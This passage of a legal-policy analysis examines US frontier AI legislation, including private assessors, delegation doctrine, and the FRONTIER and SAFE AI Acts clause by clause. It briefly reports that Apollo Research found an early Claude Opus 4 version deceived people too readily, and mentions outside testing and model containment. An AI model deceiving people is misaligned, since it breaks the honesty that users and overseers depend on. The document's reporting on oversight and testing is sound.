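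According to Hadfield and Clark, the rating agencies were also protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Congress came close to a Gujarat-style reform in 2010, when the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate complex securities. The final law called for a study first, and no such system followed.

Credit ratings are a closer parallel to AI safety than pollution readings are. A rating is also a forecast of a rare failure, and investors may not find out for years that it was too generous.

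### The constitutional limit on private power

The Constitution also limits the power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Court objected that the law gave private parties power over businesses whose interests might conflict with their own.

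Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices, and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

The Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Each quarter, a private nonprofit owned by an association of phone companies estimates what the FCC's subsidy programs will cost and how much revenue the companies will have. The FCC uses the estimates to set the companies' payments. It also appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and makes all the policy. Anyone who objects to the nonprofit's decisions can have the FCC review them afresh.

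The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. Justice Kagan answered that the estimates couldn't take effect without the agency's approval, and that this was enough "regardless of how freely given" the approval was. The Court also refused to treat two delegations that were each lawful as unlawful in combination. An AI agency with a broad mandate from Congress could therefore use private assessors, as long as they remained subordinate to it.

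The Constitution therefore requires very little of the agency. An official who signed every assessment without understanding it might satisfy *Consumers' Research*, but the public would be relying entirely on the assessor. To make competent rules, the agency needs staff who can tell when an assessor is wrong.

### Advice, triggers and vetoes

How much this limit matters for AI depends on what happens after an assessor reaches a conclusion.

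| Effect of the assessor's finding | Who makes the binding decision | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agency receives it as advice | The agency | Very low |
| The agency must decide whether to act | The agency | Low if it can reject the finding |
| The developer can't release the model | The assessor | High |

An assessor that only advises the agency resembles the coal boards of 1940, because the agency can read the assessor's report, run its own tests and reach a different conclusion.

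A trigger should also be lawful if the agency makes a real decision. A statute might give the agency 14 days to decide whether to restrict a model after an assessor finds the developer's precautions inadequate. Congress should be careful about what happens if the agency misses the deadline. The FCC's payment rate counts as approved after 14 days, but by then the agency has already reviewed the estimates and set the rate. If an assessor's finding took effect because nobody at the agency had looked at it, a court could reasonably conclude that the assessor had made the decision.

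Giving a private body a veto is the most vulnerable design because that body could stop a release without any government decision. Hadfield and Clark's plan would raise a similar problem because it would let private regulators impose requirements and collect fines. Supporters could reply that a developer might switch to another licensed assessor, and that federal workplace rules already require some electrical equipment to be certified by private laboratories. But an assessor that decided for itself how much catastrophic risk was acceptable would have much more discretion than those laboratories, which test products against published standards.

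The law on private enforcement is unsettled. Congress let a private authority investigate and punish misconduct in horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. One federal appeals court held in 2024 that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional, while others upheld them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider their decisions in light of *Consumers' Research*.

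Justice Jackson has questioned whether the Supreme Court should recognize a separate doctrine against private delegation. The law professor Sasha Volokh, whose work she cited, thinks the stronger objections to many private delegations come from other parts of the Constitution. One is the guarantee of due process, which a developer could invoke if its rivals controlled the assessor. Another is the Appointments Clause, which governs how people who exercise significant federal power are appointed.

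Congress could avoid most of these problems by requiring a government licence for each release and treating the assessor's refusal as a recommendation. An official would then have to make and sign the decision, and the developer could challenge it in court.

### Who tests frontier models now

AI developers used to rely only on their own staff to test their models by attacking them, but some now bring in outsiders. Hadfield and Clark name two research groups, METR and Apollo Research, and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. Anthropic hired Gryphon in 2023 to study whether Anthropic's systems could speed up work on biological weapons. The accounting and consulting company Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024.

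Most outside assessors work by invitation, so the developer decides what they see and what they may publish. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and could read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. Assessors' findings also don't bind developers. Earlier in 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

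The six companies have pledged to the White House to hire outside auditors, so demand could soon grow faster than the number of qualified assessors. Supporters of licensing hope a market will develop. In *What They're Saying*, where Lori Trahan's office collects praise for the FRONTIER Act, Andrew Freedman of the advocacy group Fathom calls for competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also supports the bill but wants Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

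The Illinois audit duty will add to the demand for these services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the duty from January 2028 or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

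Auditors must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict its notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

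These safeguards are weaker in some ways than the ones that failed in Gujarat. Illinois doesn't license auditors or limit how long one can work for the same developer, and the act doesn't provide for repeat checks. The developer can't pay extra for a good report, but it chooses the auditor and can hire someone else after a bad one. The main advantage over Gujarat's old system is that the report is published. It must explain the auditor's methods, disclose any conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor, so outsiders can at least see when a developer changes auditors after a critical report.

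## The FRONTIER Act of 2026, clause by clause

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give a new federal official the power to write AI safety rules and license private assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, having developed it from their June draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill has six original sponsors, three from each party (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Obernolte said it would protect Americans and give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

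The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
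| Large | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, get a yearly compliance audit, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which must report at least every six months |

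A developer has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but sold almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, which requires neither a framework nor an audit.

### Three sets of rules in 180 days

Section 3 gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates, 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules through notice and comment. They cover "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks", the licensing and oversight of IVOs, and the criteria for which changes to a model or framework require new disclosures.

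These are specific grants of power on named subjects, so courts should review the contents mainly for good reasoning. The first grant has a gap. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says developers' frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but section 4, which requires developers to have a framework, doesn't include that condition. Its penalties apply to a developer that "violates this section", so a developer could cover every item in section 4, ignore a stricter rule from the Under Secretary, and argue that it had done nothing punishable. The government would reply that minimum requirements are pointless if nobody has to meet them. That is a good argument, but Congress could make it unnecessary by adding a sentence to section 4 that requires frameworks to conform.

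The gap matters because section 4 leaves so much to the developer. A framework must include information about how the developer identifies its risk thresholds and decides whether to release a model, but the bill doesn't set the thresholds. Unless the Under Secretary's rules require more, a developer with lax thresholds could comply by describing them accurately.

The deadline is probably impossible to meet. Two White House reviews of the maximum length and a 60-day comment period would take 240 days, not counting drafting. Even if the White House took two weeks for each review and the public had only 30 days to comment, 122 days would remain to set up an office, hire engineers, write three rules and answer the comments. Courts don't usually accept a statutory deadline as good cause for skipping the comment period.

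Large developers must publish a framework a year after enactment even if the Under Secretary misses the deadline and has issued no rules. But late rules could delay verification, because very large developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take a client. The bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If the rules took 180 days and the first licence another 90, verification would begin about 21 months after enactment. If the rules took the 510 days of an ordinary rulemaking and the licence again took 90, it would take more than two and a half years.

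An administration that disliked verification could also postpone it indefinitely by licensing nobody. A rejected applicant could sue, but if a court sent the decision back, the Under Secretary could find another reason to refuse.

### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

IVOs must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Section 2 defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both.

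Congress would be making a real policy choice, and the definition should easily satisfy the intelligible-principle test. It gives more guidance than "public interest" because it specifies what an assessor should compare, though that comparison could still permit a great deal of danger.

Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Federal agencies value a life at roughly $13 million, so the disaster would cost about $1.3 trillion, and the expected loss is about $6.5 billion a year. The benefits are about three times as large, so the model passes. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would save about $3.25 billion a year in expected losses, but the definition doesn't require it because the model already passes.

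The definition also allows more danger as models become more useful. This model could pass with a yearly chance of disaster of up to about 1.5 percent if its benefits were $20 billion, and 15 percent if they were $200 billion. Few voters would call that acceptable, especially since the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers while anyone might die in the disaster.

The Under Secretary could prevent some of these results. Under the "minimum requirements for assessments" that Section 3 mandates, IVOs might have to give extra weight to very large losses or treat a cheap, unused safeguard as a deficiency. A developer would argue that such a rule changes the definition Congress wrote. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently what "outweigh" means, so Congress should settle the point itself. It could require every safeguard whose cost is reasonable compared with the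 risk it removes, and set a maximum risk that no benefit can justify exceeding.

### Licensing the verifiers

To license an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation in the models it assesses. No applicant could meet a strict reading of that phrase, because an assessor can't force a developer to fix anything. A reasonable Under Secretary would read it as a test of the assessor's methods, but a hostile one could use it to reject every applicant.

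The bill keeps IVOs within the constitutional limit on private power. An IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO finds a failure that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides whether to act.

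The drawback of this caution is that an ordinary bad report has no automatic consequence. The penalties cover failing to hire an IVO, give it access, answer it or publish its findings. Section 5 does not require the developer to carry out any recommendation. A developer could reply that it intends to do nothing, publish the critical report with permitted redactions, and still comply.

The Under Secretary might try to fill this gap through a clause on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But only IVOs hold licenses under the bill, so a court would probably read the clause as covering corrective action by IVOs, not developers.

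The developer also chooses and pays its IVO, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result for the compliance audit of large developers, but not for IVOs, whose conflicts of interest it leaves to the Under Secretary's rules. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which could help a lot because it would allow random repeat checks. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether the assessors were independent.

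An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to fail the standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives it a reason to find faults, though it could protect itself by recommending every possible precaution. The threat of losing the licence is weak when disasters are rare. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because Section 5 protects IVOs from claims over catastrophic harm, except claims for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct", which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

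### Thresholds that can only go up

The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute and financial thresholds, but the bill gives no power to lower them. It requires a review every two years, solely to decide whether an increase is warranted.

The next paragraph of the bill is hard to reconcile with the word "increase." It instructs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that the law covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but a court would almost certainly hold that this general instruction can't add the power to do so.

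Ho and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. It fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 5.3. Their data ended in 2023, so the current rate may differ. The table shows how much computation it would take in later years to match a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

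| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

If efficiency triples each year, a developer could reproduce a model at today's threshold in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under the act. The threshold would have to fall by a factor of nine to keep covering that capability, and only Congress, not the Under Secretary, could make that cut.

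The largest developers would stay covered, because they keep training bigger models. But they would only have to apply their frameworks to their frontier models, so a smaller model with dangerous abilities could be left out. A new company that trained only smaller models would not be covered at all.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The bill counts the computing used for the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention the computing behind a separate model that supplied the training data. The section on emergency orders, however, expressly covers models trained on another model's outputs. A judge comparing the two provisions would probably conclude that Congress deliberately left distilled models out of the general definition.

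Raising the threshold over time makes sense on safety grounds only if society's defenses improve faster than models at a fixed threshold do, for example through better screening of orders for dangerous DNA. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^26 operations two years from now would be as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^26 today. A rising threshold does address a fair concern about paperwork, because as training gets cheaper, a fixed one will eventually cover companies far behind the leaders.

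An increase has no upper limit, although the Under Secretary must justify it and it can't take effect for 180 days. In the delegation model, this range lets officials loosen control as much as they like but not tighten it. Congress could fix this by replacing "increase" with "adjust" and limiting each adjustment to a factor of ten in either direction.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with facts and reasons, but can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary can also skip advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it.

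| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | The developer's last chance to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

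The Secretary can renew a final order for 90 days at a time without limit, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. If the provisional order expired before the department finished the hearing and issued a final order, the department would lose the power to act on that evidence.

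At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase. Federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending contractors, where it means roughly enough evidence to support a reasonable belief. A court might borrow that low standard. The developer gets to see all the information the Secretary relied on, but the hearing officer works for the Secretary.

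Until a final order replaces a provisional one, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington reviews the final order under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard and must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit. The final order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

Acting before a hearing is probably lawful in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close dangerous mines. Mine owners could get a decision on temporary relief within five days, but an AI developer might have to wait 30. A court might accept the longer wait because AI evidence is harder to assess, but Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting a judge suspend a provisional order that no evidence supports.

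Section 2 defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists today even if the harm is years away, so the Secretary could halt almost any model with dangerous abilities, including one whose benefits an IVO had found to outweigh its risks. A judge would probably give "imminent" more of its ordinary meaning, since the section concerns emergencies. Congress should say that the harm itself must be likely to occur soon.

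The bill also discourages the Secretary from publishing methods for assessing these risks in advance. The department must apply any published methods in a technical assessment before making the finding, but it can skip the assessment if none have been published. The Under Secretary, who should have the technical staff, has only a consulting role.

An order would do little about a model that anyone can already download, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but not unconnected people who have a copy.

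Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to improvised measures such as the June export-licence letter to Anthropic, and the new procedure would be much better. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, and would have to publish final orders with redactions, but provisional orders could stay secret. The limit on using other powers would apply only when the government acts because of catastrophic risk, so an official who cited foreign espionage instead could still use export controls.

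### Agency penalties after Jarkesy

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited agencies' power to fine people. The Securities and Exchange Commission had ordered a hedge fund manager and his firm to pay $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. Six justices held that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury, because fraud is an old common-law claim and the fine was meant to punish. The Court left in place a 1977 decision that let an agency impose fines for breaking workplace safety rules, which have no close equivalent in the common law.

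Lower courts disagree about what falls between the two. In 2025 one federal appeals court threw out a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on AT&T for mishandling customers' location data. Two others upheld similar fines on Verizon and T-Mobile, reasoning that a company could refuse to pay and get a jury trial if the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review the dispute.

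The FRONTIER Act avoids the jury-trial problem in *Jarkesy* because officials can't impose fines themselves. The attorney general has to sue in federal court, where the penalty is up to $1 million a day for most violations and up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order. A developer could ask for a jury to decide whether it broke the law, and the judge would set the amount. If Congress let the Under Secretary impose fines directly, courts might uphold one for a late incident report, but a fine for a knowingly false safety report would look much like the fraud claim in *Jarkesy*.

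Relying on lawsuits makes enforcement slower and leaves it to an attorney general whom the president can fire. As a remedy, the bill lets state attorneys general sue too, except over emergency orders. But states must first opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary may, but need not, write. An administration could try to keep the states out by never issuing the regulations.

In a lawsuit over a violated emergency order, the bill bars the court from reconsidering whether a final order was valid. Willful violations can also bring up to 10 years in prison, and a provisional order that lapsed without a final one would never have received ordinary court review. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that the government can't base a criminal conviction on an administrative order if the defendant had no meaningful chance to challenge it, so a judge would probably let a defendant contest such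 an order despite the bill's wording.

### Is releasing a model speech?

A developer could also argue that an order to withhold a model violates the First Amendment. Federal appeals courts held in the early 2000s that computer code can be protected speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. In one of those cases, though, the court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government was regulating what the code did. The court applied a moderately strict test that allows such restrictions when they serve an important interest unrelated to the ideas expressed.

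The free speech argument is stronger against some restrictions than others. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, resembles publishing code, although no person can read meaning in billions of numbers. Selling access to a model on a private server looks more like offering a service, but users could object that an order blocking access cuts off information they want to receive. Stopping a company from using a model internally to run experiments hardly involves speech. The law is unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

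The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision on TikTok favors the government. The justices assumed that forcing the app's sale or closure affected speech, but upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because of the national security evidence. An order based on proof that a model can run a cyberattack would probably survive the same test, but one based on the political views in the model's output would not. The bill makes orders easier to defend by excluding risks from information already publicly accessible in much the same form.

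The ban on early court review is more vulnerable. Judges are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case. If releasing a model counts as speech, a 45-day order with no judge involved would be hard to defend. The bill preserves claims that "this section" violates the Constitution. A developer that challenged only its own order would have to persuade the court that this wording covers its claim too, though courts rarely read a law as closing off constitutional claims.

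A milder objection is that the duty to publish frameworks and reports compels speech. Courts tend to accept required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, such as test results. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain their policies on hate speech, because it thought the law forced them to take positions on contested subjects. A developer might likewise object to having to publish its opinions on catastrophic risk, so the Under Secretary's rules should concentrate on facts.

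### An office created in one line

The bill creates its main regulator, an Under Secretary "who shall be appointed by the Secretary", in a definition. No other provision sets up the office, gives it a budget or lets it pay engineers more than the ordinary federal scale. The fees it may collect can only offset the cost of the developer registry. The July bill also drops the June draft's funding for the government's testing center. Congress could still fund the new office in a spending bill.

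The Constitution requires the president to nominate the most senior officers and the Senate to confirm them. Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (June 2025), the Supreme Court considered a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive care insurers must cover for free. The health secretary appointed its members. Six justices held that they were inferior officers because the secretary could remove them at will and review their recommendations before they took effect.

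The Under Secretary would probably qualify too. The bill grants the appointment power explicitly, whereas the government in *Braidwood* had to derive it from several older laws, an argument three dissenting justices found unconvincing. The Commerce Secretary could also fire the Under Secretary, since the bill doesn't limit removal.

The bill is less clear about who supervises the Under Secretary. It lets the Under Secretary issue binding rules but doesn't expressly let the Secretary review them. In a 2021 case about patent judges, the Supreme Court held that the judges had too much power for inferior officers because no superior could review their decisions. A court would probably infer that the Secretary can review the Under Secretary's rules, but a developer could still raise the issue to challenge any rule the office issued. Expressly making the Under Secretary subject to the Secretary's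 direction would remove this risk.

That would make the appointment legally secure but wouldn't make the official more independent. The department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation, which lets senators question a candidate's knowledge and industry ties in public. After *Slaughter*, confirmation couldn't protect the official from being fired, but it would make it harder to appoint someone unqualified.

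### Faulty references

The July text contains several drafting mistakes. Judges correct obvious slips when they are sure what Congress meant, but they don't rewrite a law to improve it. Since *Loper Bright*, the agency can't settle the doubtful cases itself.

| Provision | Mistake | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 2 and 3 | They cite lettered subsections of section 2, whose paragraphs have numbers | Small, because the letters match the order of the definitions |
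| Section 3(f)(2) | It refers to companies subject to "sections 5 and 6", where 4 and 5 seem to be meant | Some doubt about whose costs count when the agency changes a threshold |
| Section 4(j)(3)(D) | To stop duplicate lawsuits, it cites the paragraph on state lawsuits where it needs the one on federal lawsuits | A state could argue that a federal case doesn't block its own |
| Section 5(p)(2)(A) | The list of punishable violations includes a subsection that puts no duty on developers, and omits two that do | No listed fine for destroying records or withholding an unredacted report from the government |
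| Section 2(2) | It defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary" | A directly owned subsidiary might not count |

The last two could cause serious problems. Courts interpret penalties narrowly, so a judge would be reluctant to add the missing violations to the list. The attorney general could still seek a court order for the unredacted report, but until a court issued one, the developer could refuse without risking a fine. The affiliate definition could let a company keep revenue or AI spending in a directly owned subsidiary and argue that it belongs in a lower tier. Most laws avoid this by covering both direct and indirect control.

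The sponsor's posted copy also prints the compute threshold as "10✖26" operations, which literally means 260. This may only be a typesetting error, and no judge would apply a threshold of 260, since it would cover every AI model in use.

### Overriding state law

The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

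The July bill is narrower. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. States could still regulate the protection of minors, their own purchases of AI, and businesses that use AI systems. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315. But "new" might mean either duties that federal law doesn't already impose or duties that states adopt in the future. On the second reading, the clause wouldn't block those three existing laws. Courts would have to decide which reading applies, and the sponsors' summary wouldn't bind them.

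Obernolte and his allies argue that one national standard spares developers from having to follow different rules in different states. The argument is most persuasive for incident reports and audits, where three states could otherwise require three versions of the same document.

The override, however, protects the developer of any AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose training efficiency triples each year and a startup trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations two years from now. The model would match one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations today, but the startup would have no duties under the federal act, and no state could require it to publish a safety framework. Limiting the override to developers that have duties under the federal act would close this gap.

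Even so, the bill won over some consumer advocates. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* quotes an analysis by Public Knowledge, a consumer group, that called for binding rules instead of voluntary ones. In September the group joined a coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The July bill fully met only the request for audits, and only for the largest developers.

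Industry proposals were closer to the bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic showed lawmakers, which Politico obtained in October. The draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk, as under the FRONTIER Act. The damage figures also appear in California's law, so this similarity isn't good evidence that Anthropic shaped the House bill.

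### The November bills

Before the bill's next version, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, pressed for a committee vote in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he also wanted provisions on containing models during testing, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. According to Hashim and colleagues, it still relies on private verifiers but would leave stronger state laws in force. That makes the compute threshold less dangerous, because California or New York could cover the models that fall below it. The bill may also have lost its Republican leader, Obernolte, because of the change. He and Trahan were still talking in early December, but he had not formally joined the new version.

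On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. Maloy, a Utah Republican, also stresses that states could set their own safeguards, so opposition to overriding state law isn't confined to Democrats. Beyer calls the outline a blueprint and asks experts for comments. The sponsors had a discussion draft about two weeks later.

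| | FRONTIER Act, July | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Private IVOs | Government staff placed inside the companies |
| Safety standard | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, in the IVO's judgment | Standards that the government sets |
| Power to block a model | Emergency orders over imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency orders, and a power to block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
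| Stronger state laws | Overridden in three areas | Left in force |

The SAFE draft delegates far more. The Commerce Department's testing center could limit how fast capabilities grow and require specific levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The major questions doctrine should be a small threat because the bill names these powers, but Congress would still have to state what the limits are for and how the center should choose them.

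The greater difficulty is practical, because nobody has an agreed measure of how fast AI capabilities are growing, and the center would have to invent one despite its small budget and unstable leadership. The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Courts could apply that rule before the center writes standards, but only after harm had occurred.

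Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Any that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
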